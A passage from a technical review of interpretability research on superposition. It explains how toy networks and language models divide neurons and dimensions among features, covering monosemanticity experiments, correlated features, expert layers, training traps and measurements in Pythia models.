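These features share a direction as well as a neuron. They form antipodal pairs with a capacity of 1/2 each, while other dimensions go unused. All the features are equally important and equally rare, so neither importance nor sparsity could predict which ones share. A pair on one neuron has exactly the same loss here as two features on separate neurons, so the random initialization determines which arrangement forms.

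That tie depends on features never being active together. If they sometimes are, an antipodal pair produces errors that separate neurons would avoid. But once a pair has formed, small training steps won't break it up, even with a weak penalty. To leave the neuron, a feature first has to put a small weight $\varepsilon$ on another neuron, which raises the penalty in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but reduces interference only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Interference could still separate two features earlier, while both have weights on many neurons. Experiments are needed to find out how many collisions would survive when features are sometimes active together.

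Lecomte et al. find that noise in the neurons can cause incidental polysemanticity even without an explicit penalty. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related hypothesis that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes it risky to rely on a single neuron, so training may spread one feature over several. Each of those neurons may then respond to several features.

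### Equal loss with very different neurons

In the accidental pairs, the loss is the same whether or not the features share a dimension. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found something similar on a larger scale, in networks where several features are active at once.

One experiment used 512 equally important features, each active on 1/64 of inputs, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers before they reached the network. Although the features overlapped in this input, the network had 1,024 ReLU neurons, two for every feature, with which to recover the original 512 values. Each feature was then switched on alone at full strength, and a neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

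Training with higher learning rates (larger training steps) produced many more monosemantic neurons but practically the same loss. In the network with the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had a nearly monosemantic one. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what those networks were computing.

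The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron's output at zero until its input passes a threshold, which filters out weak signals from overlapping features. In one of the networks, the monosemantic neurons didn't respond to a feature until its value reached about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, the threshold was about 0.3, since a weak signal was then less likely to be interference. A second neuron for the same feature let the output change slope once more, so the network could treat strong signals as almost free of interference.

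This suggested a way to make networks more monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1. No neuron was active at first, which left nothing to train, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic even at low learning rates, with a comparable loss.

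About 65 polysemantic neurons always remained, one more than the 64 input numbers. With 32 inputs there were 33, and with 128 there were 130. Together, these neurons computed a roughly linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to its feature. A linear function of 64 numbers has at most 64 independent parts, which explains why about 64 neurons were enough. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't explain the extra one. These neurons respond to every feature because the function they compute involves every feature, and adding neurons to the network wouldn't change that.

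"Equal loss" also needs some qualification. When Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons, they compared networks that started with negative biases to networks that started with biases around zero:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
| --- | --- |
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

On an absolute-value task with 2,048 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had clearly lower losses. Dedicated neurons seem to be the better solution for these tasks when the network has enough neurons, but their advantage can be so small that training often fails to produce them. Jermyn and colleagues weakly favour the view that polysemantic neurons result from a network having too few neurons.

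More neurons also require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to compensate by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary narrower networks did better with the same computation. The neuron-splitting method in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* had more success, so the method of removing connections may matter.

### When sparser features give cleaner neurons

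Jermyn and colleagues also varied how often features were active. The number of monosemantic neurons was highest when features were active on about 3% of inputs, then fell as features became denser, with almost none left at 25%. Elhage and colleagues had found the opposite in their absolute-value networks with 40 neurons, where denser features made neurons more monosemantic.

The two experiments have different bottlenecks. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, every feature arrives separately but there are too few neurons, and sharing neurons causes less error when features are sparser. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues have enough neurons, but the features arrive compressed into 64 numbers. When each feature is active 25% of the time, an average input has 128 active features, and no neuron can reliably pick one of them out of those 64 numbers. Making the features sparser allows a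 neuron to isolate one.

Below 3%, the number of monosemantic neurons fell again, but this seems to be a training problem. Rare features take longer to learn, and the helpful negative biases had mostly decayed by then. Slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons. When features had unequal frequencies, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off, probably because the rarest features were still getting their own neurons. A feature may therefore lack its own neuron because training stopped too early.

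The change from monosemantic to polysemantic neurons was smooth in these networks, with no sign of the abrupt switches that Elhage and colleagues saw with five neurons. A 2026 conference abstract, *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, applies catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps under gradual change, to similar toy models and may help explain when to expect a jump.

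The effect of the L1 penalty also differs between experiments. In the model of Lecomte et al., it leads to accidental sharing of neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found that too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons, and that the best strength gave about as many monosemantic neurons as their bias method. The penalty pushes each feature onto few neurons, but it doesn't ensure that different features use different neurons. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, eight features are active at a time, so features that share a neuron often interfere with each other. Training probably separates them to reduce this interference, which doesn't arise in the model of Lecomte et al. because only one feature is active at a time.

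### The loss function can favor ambiguous neurons

All the experiments above measure squared error. Language models instead train on *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue that this loss favors polysemantic neurons even without superposition.

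They had hoped to remove superposition by making hidden layers very sparse, and went as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still responded to several features.

They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. There are four features, A to D. Exactly one is present on each input, all are equally common, and each predicts a different next token. The network gives equal probability to all the tokens that fit the neuron's state. The last column below adds the squared error for comparison:

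| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $\ln4=1.39$ | 0.75 |
| A only | $\tfrac34\ln3=0.82$ | 0.50 |
| A and B | $\ln2=0.69$ | 0.50 |

If the neuron fires only on A, its output identifies A but leaves three possible tokens the rest of the time. If it fires on A and B, its output always leaves two possible tokens, and the network's average loss is lower.

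The general rule is simple. If the neuron fires on a fraction $q$ of inputs, it lowers the cross-entropy by

$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

which is largest at $q=1/2$. A neuron for one feature that occurs on 1% of inputs lowers the loss by 0.056, whereas a neuron that fires on a collection of features covering half of all inputs lowers it by 0.69. So the rarer the features are, the more there is to gain from grouping them. A feature gets the neuron to itself only if it is present about half the time, or if no combination comes closer to half.

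Under squared error, firing on A only and firing on both A and B tie unless one feature is more important. If errors on A count double, firing on A only gives a loss of 0.50, while firing on both gives 0.63. When features are equally common, it is always best under squared error to fire only on the most important one. This fits Bricken and colleagues' remark that squared error may produce ties and may favor monosemantic neurons for some patterns of importance. The toy models' prediction that important features get their own neurons therefore depends partly on the loss function.

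Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models. The four-feature example, which has fewer neurons than features, is too small to establish that by itself. With three neurons, A, B and C could have one each, D could be represented by none of them firing, and the loss would be zero. But the example shows that preventing superposition isn't enough when neurons are scarce, and Bricken and colleagues' experiments with real training data suggest the same.

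Other studies are divided on whether dedicated neurons help or hurt performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites one study in which making a model less monosemantic improved its performance, and another in which monosemanticity rose with the model's capacity.

### Which features get their own neuron

When neurons are scarce, something ties features to the axes and the loss is squared error, importance predicts which features get their own neurons much as it predicts which get their own directions. The most important features keep their own neurons longest. It is unknown whether importance also predicts this when neurons are plentiful, because Lecomte et al. and Jermyn et al. gave all features the same importance. An important feature might be as likely as any other to land on an occupied neuron, since the neuron with its largest starting weight is random. Alternatively, the model might learn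 an important feature faster, so that it occupies its neuron before other features do.

Sparsity predicts dedicated neurons less reliably than it predicts dedicated directions. Whether sparser features mean more or fewer monosemantic neurons depends on whether the network is short of neurons or short of information about which features are present. Counting the polysemantic neurons in a trained network can't settle this, but training wider versions could help. Sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should mostly disappear once every feature can have the neurons it needs. Accidental sharing should fall only in proportion to $1/m$, and neurons that serve all features at once should remain at any width.

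## Experiments: correlated features, expert layers and training dynamics

The experiments so far mostly used independent features and networks that apply the same weights to every input, and researchers often kept only the best of several runs. In real networks, features are correlated, some layers apply different sets of weights to different inputs, and developers usually train a large model only once. Each of these differences can change which features get a dedicated dimension, even when importance and sparsity stay the same.

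### Features that occur together or exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of dependence between features. In a *correlated set*, all the features are active on the same inputs, but their values vary independently. In an *anticorrelated set*, at most one feature is active on any input.

The models represented correlated features at right angles when they had enough capacity. With less capacity, they placed the features close together, so that the interference was positive. With still less, they merged the features into a single direction representing their sum. Anticorrelated features tended to share dimensions, with negative interference where possible.

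The calculation for two features in one dimension shows why. Let both have importance 1 and firing probability $p$, and let $q$ be the probability that both are active. An antipodal pair of unit vectors makes errors only when both are active, so its loss is $q/3$. If the model merges the features instead, with a weight of $1/\sqrt2$ each, both outputs equal $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The squared errors then add up to 1/6 on average when one feature is active and 1/12 when both are, for a total loss of

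$$\frac{2(p-q)}6+\frac q{12}=\frac p3-\frac q4$$

The antipodal pair is better when $q<4p/7$, that is, when the second feature is active on less than 57% of the inputs that contain the first. For independent features, $q=p^2$, which gives the familiar boundary $p=4/7$. If the features never occur together, $q=0$ and the antipodal pair has no loss, however common the features are. If they always occur together, $q=p$ and merging has a loss of $p/12$, compared with $p/3$ for the antipodal pair and $p/3-p^2/4$ for dropping one feature. Sparsity predicted sharing in the earlier experiments because it determined how often independent features were active together.

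Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in a model with three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the pairs gradually merged, until the model did the same as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

A model can also keep correlated features orthogonal by having them share dimensions with unrelated features. When a model had to represent two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, training often arranged them in an octahedron, with one feature from each set in every antipodal pair. Each feature has a capacity of only 1/2, but the three features in a set are orthogonal, so they don't interfere with each other. In larger models, the features within each set were still nearly orthogonal. If the same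 is true of real networks, features could behave as if they had dedicated dimensions on inputs that activate only one set.

### When interference helps

Two merged features have a capacity of 1/2 each, the same as in an antipodal pair. If the two features always have equal values, the merged arrangement has zero loss, because each feature's own signal supplies half of its output and interference from the other feature supplies the rest.

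Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference* and show that it can involve more than two features. If the data vary in at most $m$ directions, a linear model can project onto those directions and recover every feature exactly. The interference on feature $i$ is then $(1-|w_i|^2)\,x_i$, which adds to the signal $|w_i|^2\,x_i$ to give $x_i$.

The first experiment used models trained on 12 features arranged in a ring, with nearby features correlated. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model placed the features on a circle, as the linear model did. From six to ten dimensions, it used antipodal pairs. Six dimensions are just enough to hold 12 features in pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

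Prieto and colleagues then replaced the synthetic data with text from Wikipedia. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common ones such as prepositions, and was 1 if the word appeared in a passage and 0 otherwise. This made the correlations realistic while keeping the features known. The network was the usual ReLU autoencoder.

With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared weights. Storing features as vectors of length 1 requires a total squared length about equal to the number of features stored, whereas a projection requires a total of only $m$. Weight decay therefore favors arrangements that use correlations.

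The names of the months formed a circle, since neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No month was at right angles to the others, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance. When features are correlated, a feature's capacity doesn't equal the share of variance that its own readout recovers, so a low capacity here doesn't imply poor recovery.

"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The model hardly reproduced it when it was the only active word. In real passages, where related words also occurred, the model recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles", and the context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing it. Someone who tested one feature at a time would conclude that the model had dropped the word.

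Word frequency still mattered. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level. As the width increased, the months became nearly orthogonal before the Roman numerals did. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a general rule for when a model uses correlations and when it filters out interference.

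Feature vectors can also overlap because they encode positions along a few shared coordinates. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Its vectors for 1,000 cities formed a map, although no two cities were correlated in the data. The network was representing two coordinates, and it kept 93% accuracy when the researchers removed everything except those two directions. Counting each city as a separate feature would suggest that many features share dimensions, when the network actually has two features and enough room for both.

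### Features that matter at different times

*Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post, tests whether features that are never important at the same time also share dimensions. It uses 20 independent features in 10 dimensions. Half the features counted towards the loss only on inputs labelled "comedy", and the other half only on inputs labelled "tragedy". Each feature was equally likely to be active on either kind of input.

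The resulting models looked like ones trained with fixed importances. They represented about 16 to 18 features, and features from the same half interfered as readily as features from different halves. When the author instead set the features to zero in the context where they didn't matter, the model represented all 20, and features in the same half no longer interfered.

A feature that is unimportant on some input still causes interference if it is active. Since the features and the weights don't depend on the label, the expected loss is the same as if each feature had its average importance on every input. Marginal benefit therefore needs no new term for conditional importance. A network that could detect the context might still gain by replacing "repetition" with "repetition in a comedy", because such combined features are mutually exclusive.

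The marginal-benefit rule still describes the best allocation when features are correlated, because its loss function already assumes the best weights for each set of capacities. But a feature's marginal benefit then depends on which features it overlaps with. If two features always have equal values, half a dimension for each is enough to recover both, and more capacity adds nothing, whatever their importance and frequency. The formulas from the quadratic model assume independence, so they don't apply to correlated features. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the effect of correlation depends on the distribution of the features and on the training objective.

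### Expert layers

A *mixture of experts* splits a layer into smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses a few of them for each input. Many large language models use this design because it saves computation. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, built a toy version in which each expert is a ReLU autoencoder with its own weights and $m$ dimensions. The router picks the $k$ highest-scoring of the $E$ experts, and the output is a weighted sum of their reconstructions.

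For the phase diagrams, they used two features with one dimension per expert, three features with one dimension per expert, and three features with two. Only one expert was active on each input. They varied the sparsity of all the features and the importance of the last feature. At each setting, they trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The maps had the usual sharp boundaries with a single expert, but most of these disappeared with two or three experts, and features changed more gradually from dropped to shared or dedicated. One expert usually came to specialize in the most important feature. Between sparsities of about 0.48 and 0.7, several of the maps were a patchwork of all three outcomes. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to different arrangements having similar losses.

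Some of this blurring may come from training. Losses varied more between neighbouring settings in models with more experts, and Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that unstable training is the reason. The trained expert layers lack sharp boundaries in the maps, but the best possible arrangement might still change abruptly.

They also argue that the share of active experts, $k/E$, describes these models better than feature sparsity or importance does. Their experiments don't establish this, because the phase diagrams lowered $k/E$ by adding experts, which also added dimensions. With as many experts as features, the layer had at least one dimension per feature, so it is unsurprising that features shared dimensions less.

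Another experiment kept the total at 20 dimensions for 100 equally important features:

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Share of experts active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 20 | 1 |
| 4 experts, 1 active | 5 | 1/4 |
| 10 experts, 2 active | 2 | 1/5 |
| 20 experts, 5 active | 1 | 1/4 |

The number of represented features per dimension fell from each row to the next. The share of active experts, $k/E$, hardly differed between the three expert models, so it can't explain the trend among them. The number or size of the experts might explain it, but $k$ changed as well. Isolating the effect of $k/E$ would require varying $k$ while keeping the experts the same.

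The ordinary autoencoder had the lowest loss at every sparsity, even though its features shared dimensions more than those in the expert models. The gap in loss narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Experts can reduce sharing because the router changes which features occur together in an expert's inputs. With two features and three one-dimensional experts, the best model Chaudhari and colleagues show used one expert for inputs with only the first feature, another for inputs with only the second, and the third for inputs with both. The first two experts can each dedicate their dimension to a single feature, regardless of overall sparsity. In principle, if at most two of 20 features are ever active, 190 experts with two dimensions each could cover every pair without interference.

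Importance still affects which features get dedicated dimensions inside an expert. Chaudhari and colleagues initialized the routers of some models so that each expert started with a random group of five features. Each expert then gave a dedicated direction only to the most important feature or features in its group. When the features were instead grouped in order of importance, the first expert gave dedicated directions to four of its five features, and the other experts gave them to none of theirs. The router's starting weights therefore matter too, because they determine which features compete for an expert's dimensions.

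Dedicated dimensions were rare in larger models. With 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, experts averaged 0.7 dedicated features after ordinary random initialization and 1.0 after an initialization that assigned features to experts.

The capacities in these models again add up to the total number of dimensions. One can also apply the marginal-benefit rule to each expert, using only the inputs that the router sends there. But the rule can't determine the routing, because moving an input to another expert changes the sparsity and correlations of both experts' inputs. Training has to find the routing and the capacities together.

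Evidence from trained language models is mixed. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in expert layers are less polysemantic than those in ordinary layers, and for this reason it treats whole experts as interpretable units. But *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the features that send an input to a given expert often have little in common. Both findings can be true, since an expert may contain neurons that are fairly monosemantic but cover several unrelated topics.

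### How a network settles for a worse arrangement

Even with independent features and a single set of weights, training may not reach the best arrangement. McGrath's exact calculation showed that the loss can have two separate minima when two features share one dimension. Chen and colleagues studied the problem with six equally important features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active on each input.

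The hexagon has the lowest loss of the shapes Chen and colleagues classified, but squares and pentagons are also *critical points*, where the gradient is zero. In training, the loss stayed level while the network was near one of these shapes, then dropped suddenly as it moved to another. One common sequence went from a square to a pentagon where the network output zero for the missing feature, and then to a pentagon where it output the feature's average. They never saw a network take the last step, from a pentagon to the hexagon. A network that stops at the second pentagon has a loss 28% above the hexagon's.

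The missing feature can stay missing because of its bias. If its embedding vector is short and its bias is strongly negative, its readout stays below zero on every input, so the ReLU always outputs zero. Small changes to the vector or the bias then have no effect on the loss, so the gradient is exactly zero and gradient descent can't update them. Researchers call such a feature *dead*. Bal's undertrained models recovered with more steps, but longer training alone won't revive a dead feature.

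Chen and colleagues compared training to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights given $N$ training examples. An arrangement with loss $L$ is favored when

$$NL+\lambda\ln N$$

is small, leaving out smaller terms. The number $\lambda$, the *local learning coefficient*, measures complexity. In simple cases it is half the number of independent directions in weight space in which the loss rises. The pentagon that outputs zero for the missing feature has $\lambda=7$ and the hexagon has $\lambda=8.5$. The difference is 1.5 because the missing feature's vector and bias, three numbers in all, can vary freely in the pentagon but not in the hexagon.

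With few examples, the pentagon is therefore more probable despite its higher loss. The theory predicted a switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. Their training runs used 1,000 examples, so both the loss and the Bayesian calculation favored the hexagon, but gradient descent didn't reach it. They suggest that the two shapes may be far apart or separated by a region of high loss. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon may also be possible but very unlikely.

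### The same six features at lower sparsity

Neubauer and Assis extended these runs to inputs with several active features. Their features are either 0 or 1, and at least one is active on every input. They trained 200 networks at each sparsity from a noisy square and another 200 from the hexagon that is best for very sparse features. The table lists the shapes outlined by the embedding vectors in the best runs:

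| Sparsity | Average number of active features | Shape with the lowest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.964 and above | 1.2 or fewer | Hexagon |
| 0.938 | 1.3 | Pentagon |
| 0.892 | 1.5 | Pentagon or square |
| 0.811 | 1.9 | Squares |
| 0.671 | 2.6 | Triangles and squares |
| 0.426 | 3.9 | Pentagons with positive biases |

At the highest sparsities, the hexagon is substantially better. With vectors of length $\sqrt2$ and biases of −1, an active feature produces $2-1=1$ at its own output and $1-1=0$ at its neighbours', so the hexagon makes no errors when one feature is active. (With the uniform values used by Chen and colleagues, these weights would have a much higher loss than the best hexagon, which has shorter vectors.) But the networks that started from a noisy square rarely reached the hexagon. Many kept their square or ended with one or more dead features, which seems to be the main reason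 for their higher average loss. A few extra runs suggested that larger training steps would produce the hexagon more often.

Starting from the hexagon usually led to a good solution, even when features were dense. At a sparsity of 0.426, however, some of these networks ended as squares with a loss of about 0.25, compared with about 0.15 for the best ones.

Some runs at that sparsity ended in a triangle, with one feature taking a whole dimension and the other five sharing the second. The loss was close to the best Neubauer and Assis found. All six features had the same importance and sparsity, so neither property could predict which feature got the dedicated dimension. Neubauer and Assis traced this solution to a relatively large starting value for one bias.

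These results are consistent with the marginal-benefit rule, which describes the best allocation, not the path training takes. The rule predicts some traps, because increasing returns can make every small transfer of capacity harmful even when a large one would help. Dead features are a different kind of trap. The rule assumes that every bias is optimal for the given allocation, but a dead feature's bias is not. More capacity would help if the bias were better, but the gradient is zero at the current bias.

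An arrangement that uses the whole capacity budget isn't necessarily a good one either. Ivanov and colleagues argue that such arrangements are stable under gradient descent with very small steps. But a square, a regular pentagon and a regular hexagon each use both dimensions fully, so total capacity doesn't show which of them is best.

### Capacity changes in jumps

Elhage and colleagues also tracked each feature's capacity during training, in a model with many equally important features that all ended in antipodal pairs. Some features jumped from one capacity to another and swapped places, rather than drifting smoothly towards 1/2. The loss fell suddenly when these jumps happened. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

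Features in this model are in small blocks, so a feature usually has to leave one block and join another to change its share of capacity. This would explain why capacity changes in jumps. If capacity could move freely, the marginal-benefit rule would suggest gradual transfers from features that benefit less to features that benefit more. Because of the jumps, a feature's capacity partway through training may be a poor predictor of its final capacity.

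Training can also reach the same geometry by different routes. In the model with two correlated sets of three features, the network first learned a linear solution similar to PCA, then separated the features in distinct stages. After the early stages, some runs went straight to antipodal pairs, while others first formed an antiprism (two triangles twisted relative to each other). The octahedron was a strong attractor despite these differences.

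## Observations: what trained language models show

The features of a trained language model are unknown, so researchers testing the toy models' predictions in one have to estimate each feature's importance, firing probability and capacity. The usual estimation methods can produce the predicted pattern even if the network doesn't have it.

### Estimating what toy models take as given

Researchers usually look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that reconstructs a layer's activations through a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active at once. These units are called *latents*, and together they form a *dictionary*. Each latent has a direction in the original layer, which researchers hope matches one feature.

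A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features has an allocation problem of its own. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1, takes the value $z$ when active and doesn't overlap with other features. Let the autoencoder's loss be its squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activation of its latents. Giving this feature a latent then lowers the average loss by

$$p\,(z-\lambda/2)^2$$

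as long as $z>\lambda/2$. Among equally strong features, the dictionary does best to list the most frequent ones, even if the network gives them all the same capacity. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for more consistent dictionaries, includes a simulation with 800 true features and only 80 latents. How well the dictionary recovered a feature depended on the feature's frequency.

Estimated firing probabilities also depend on the dictionary's design and width. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that in most of the designs it compares, the most frequently firing latent was typically active on about 99% of inputs, but in TopK dictionaries, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, it was active on 60%. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) finds that latents in wider dictionaries respond less reliably to text similar to the text that usually activates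 them. If a latent misses half the occurrences of its feature, the feature's estimated frequency is half its true value.

Capacity is even harder to measure because the formula for $C_i$ needs the overlaps with every other feature. If 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions equally, each has a capacity of 0.10, but a dictionary that finds a random half of them overestimates it at about 0.18. A dictionary can also underestimate capacity by splitting one feature into two latents with the same direction, which makes a feature with its own dimension look like two features with half a dimension each.

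Importance has no exact counterpart in a language model, because the loss doesn't weight features. One substitute is a latent's mean squared activation, but this also depends on how often the latent fires. Another is how much the model's loss rises when researchers remove the feature. That measures how much the network uses the feature after allocating its capacity, so a feature may look unimportant only because it received little capacity.

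Good scores on standard evaluations don't establish that a dictionary's latents are real features. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### Token vectors overlap

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore) treats each token as a feature, which avoids the need for a dictionary. The last layer of a language model has one vector per token. Researchers can read these vectors directly from the weights and count how often each token occurs.

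In a ReLU toy model trained on features of unequal frequency, weight decay controlled how much the features overlapped. With strong weight decay, the model represented only the most frequent features, with little interference. With weak or negative decay, it represented all the features with overlapping vectors. More frequent features had longer vectors and smaller overlaps. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, common features had shorter vectors despite getting more space, so length alone is a poor guide to how a model divides its dimensions.

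The two regimes predict different losses as width grows. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. If the model keeps the top $m$ features and drops the others, the loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of the dropped ones, which for $\alpha>1$ falls as

$$\sum_{i>m} i^{-\alpha}\;\propto\; m^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

If the model represents every feature, the loss comes from interference. For a wide range of frequency distributions, this loss falls as $1/m$, as in the large-$n$ theory.

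Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open language models. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. Token frequencies followed a power law with exponent $\alpha$ near 1, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell as $m$ to the power $-0.91\pm0.04$. With $\alpha=1$ and 50,000 tokens, a model that dropped rare tokens would lower this part of the loss by only about 35% when its width grew from 1,000 to 4,000. The measured exponent gives a 72% reduction, close to the 75% that $1/m$ predicts.

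This is fairly good evidence that language models represent many more tokens than they have dimensions. We can't tell from it which tokens overlap less with the others, because Liu, Liu and Gore averaged the overlaps over all tokens. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$.

### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer holds from a dictionary's activations. Let $q_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is

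$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big)$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give $F=4$. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, $F$ is 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and values above 1 mean features have to share neurons.

To check the measure, they trained 100 toy models with 20 features, 5 neurons and importances of $0.7^i$, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They first measured superposition from each model's weights, then trained a 40-latent dictionary on its activations and estimated it again from the dictionary. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. An alternative measure, based on the total squared length of the weight vectors, worked on the toy models directly but not on the dictionaries, where it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct values were between 1 and 4.

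Bereska and colleagues measured the number of effective features in Pythia-70M, a small model from an open family that researchers often use for such studies. The number was highest in an early MLP layer, the type of layer that contains neurons. They give two counts for that layer, about 5,600 and about 10,000, and the larger is 20 times the layer's number of neurons. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because absolute counts depend on the dictionary. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary.

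Bereska and colleagues' most relevant result for sparsity comes from small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. They gave these models fewer and fewer dimensions. The number of effective features never exceeded the number of dimensions, and performance collapsed once there were too few dimensions for the roughly 10 to 12 features the tasks needed. They suggest that these features are active too consistently to share dimensions, which would be consistent with the toy models. But they didn't vary the sparsity, so this explanation remains untested.

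$F$ gives one total per layer, and each $q_i$ is a latent's share of the total activity, not of the layer's dimensions. Two equally active latents have equal $q_i$ even if one has a dimension to itself and the other overlaps with hundreds of features. The correlation of 0.94 therefore validates the measure as an estimate of how much features share dimensions overall, but not as a way to identify which features share them.

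### Squeezing a language model into fewer dimensions

If capacity is scarce, making a model narrower should make it lose its least valuable features. Sarkar and Deka (2026) apply this idea to *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*. Students of a given size often stop improving at a loss above zero, and they attribute much of this *loss floor* to the student having too few dimensions.

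They assume that a student of width $m$ can hold $r=m/(p\ln(1/p))$ features, the same number as in the large-$n$ theory for narrow layers. They also assume that it keeps the most important ones. The floor is then the total loss from the features that don't fit:

$$L^*=\sum_{i>r} I_i\,E[x_i^2]$$

Sarkar and Deka tested the formula on 48 configurations of the toy model, with importances proportional to $1/i$. Predicted and actual floors had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranked them well. The predictions were off by 94% on average, but the paper also reports a median accuracy above 93%. A few very large percentage errors could explain the difference, perhaps where the true floor was close to zero.

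For the language model test, the teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. A dictionary for its middle layer had 28,665 live latents, about 218 of them active at a time. For these numbers the formula gives 27 features per dimension, so representing all of them would take 1,065 dimensions, slightly more than the teacher has. Sarkar and Deka used mean squared activation as the importance of each latent and trained five students:

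| Student width | Features the formula keeps | Predicted floor | Observed floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The observed floor measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The predicted floor is in different units, so Sarkar and Deka fitted a straight line to relate the two. The line, 8.97 times the predicted floor plus 0.623, accounts for 99.3% of the variance in the observed floor.

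This agreement is weaker than it looks. The line uses two fitted numbers for five points, and a power law plus a constant, which uses three fitted numbers and no information about features, fits slightly better, at 99.8%. The students also differed in total size, from 18 million to 405 million parameters, and not only in the width of one layer. The formula predicts almost none of the 0.586 floor for the student that was as wide as its teacher.

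The critical width is also sensitive to the dictionary. For an earlier layer, Sarkar and Deka mention an average of about 7,400 active latents in one place and 235 in another. They get a critical width of 1,147 using the second figure, but the first would give about 10,600.

Sarkar and Deka also trained classifiers to detect six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. All six remained easy to detect in the narrowest student, with accuracy changing by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the loss comes from thousands of fine-grained features that matter little individually. This fits the idea that networks keep important features, but the study did not check which individual features survived. The calculation assumes that features are kept in order of importance, and a different order could also give a floor that falls with width.

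### Common contexts and rare phrases

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared different kinds of features in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an early study of allocation. They trained *sparse probes*, classifiers limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe works well with a single neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature.

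*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* predicted that compound words such as "social security" would share neurons, because a language has a huge number of them and each is rare. For all 21 compound words tested, some early-layer neurons distinguished the phrase from its separate words almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The model can still detect a phrase by combining several neurons. In Pythia-1B, the summed activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed.

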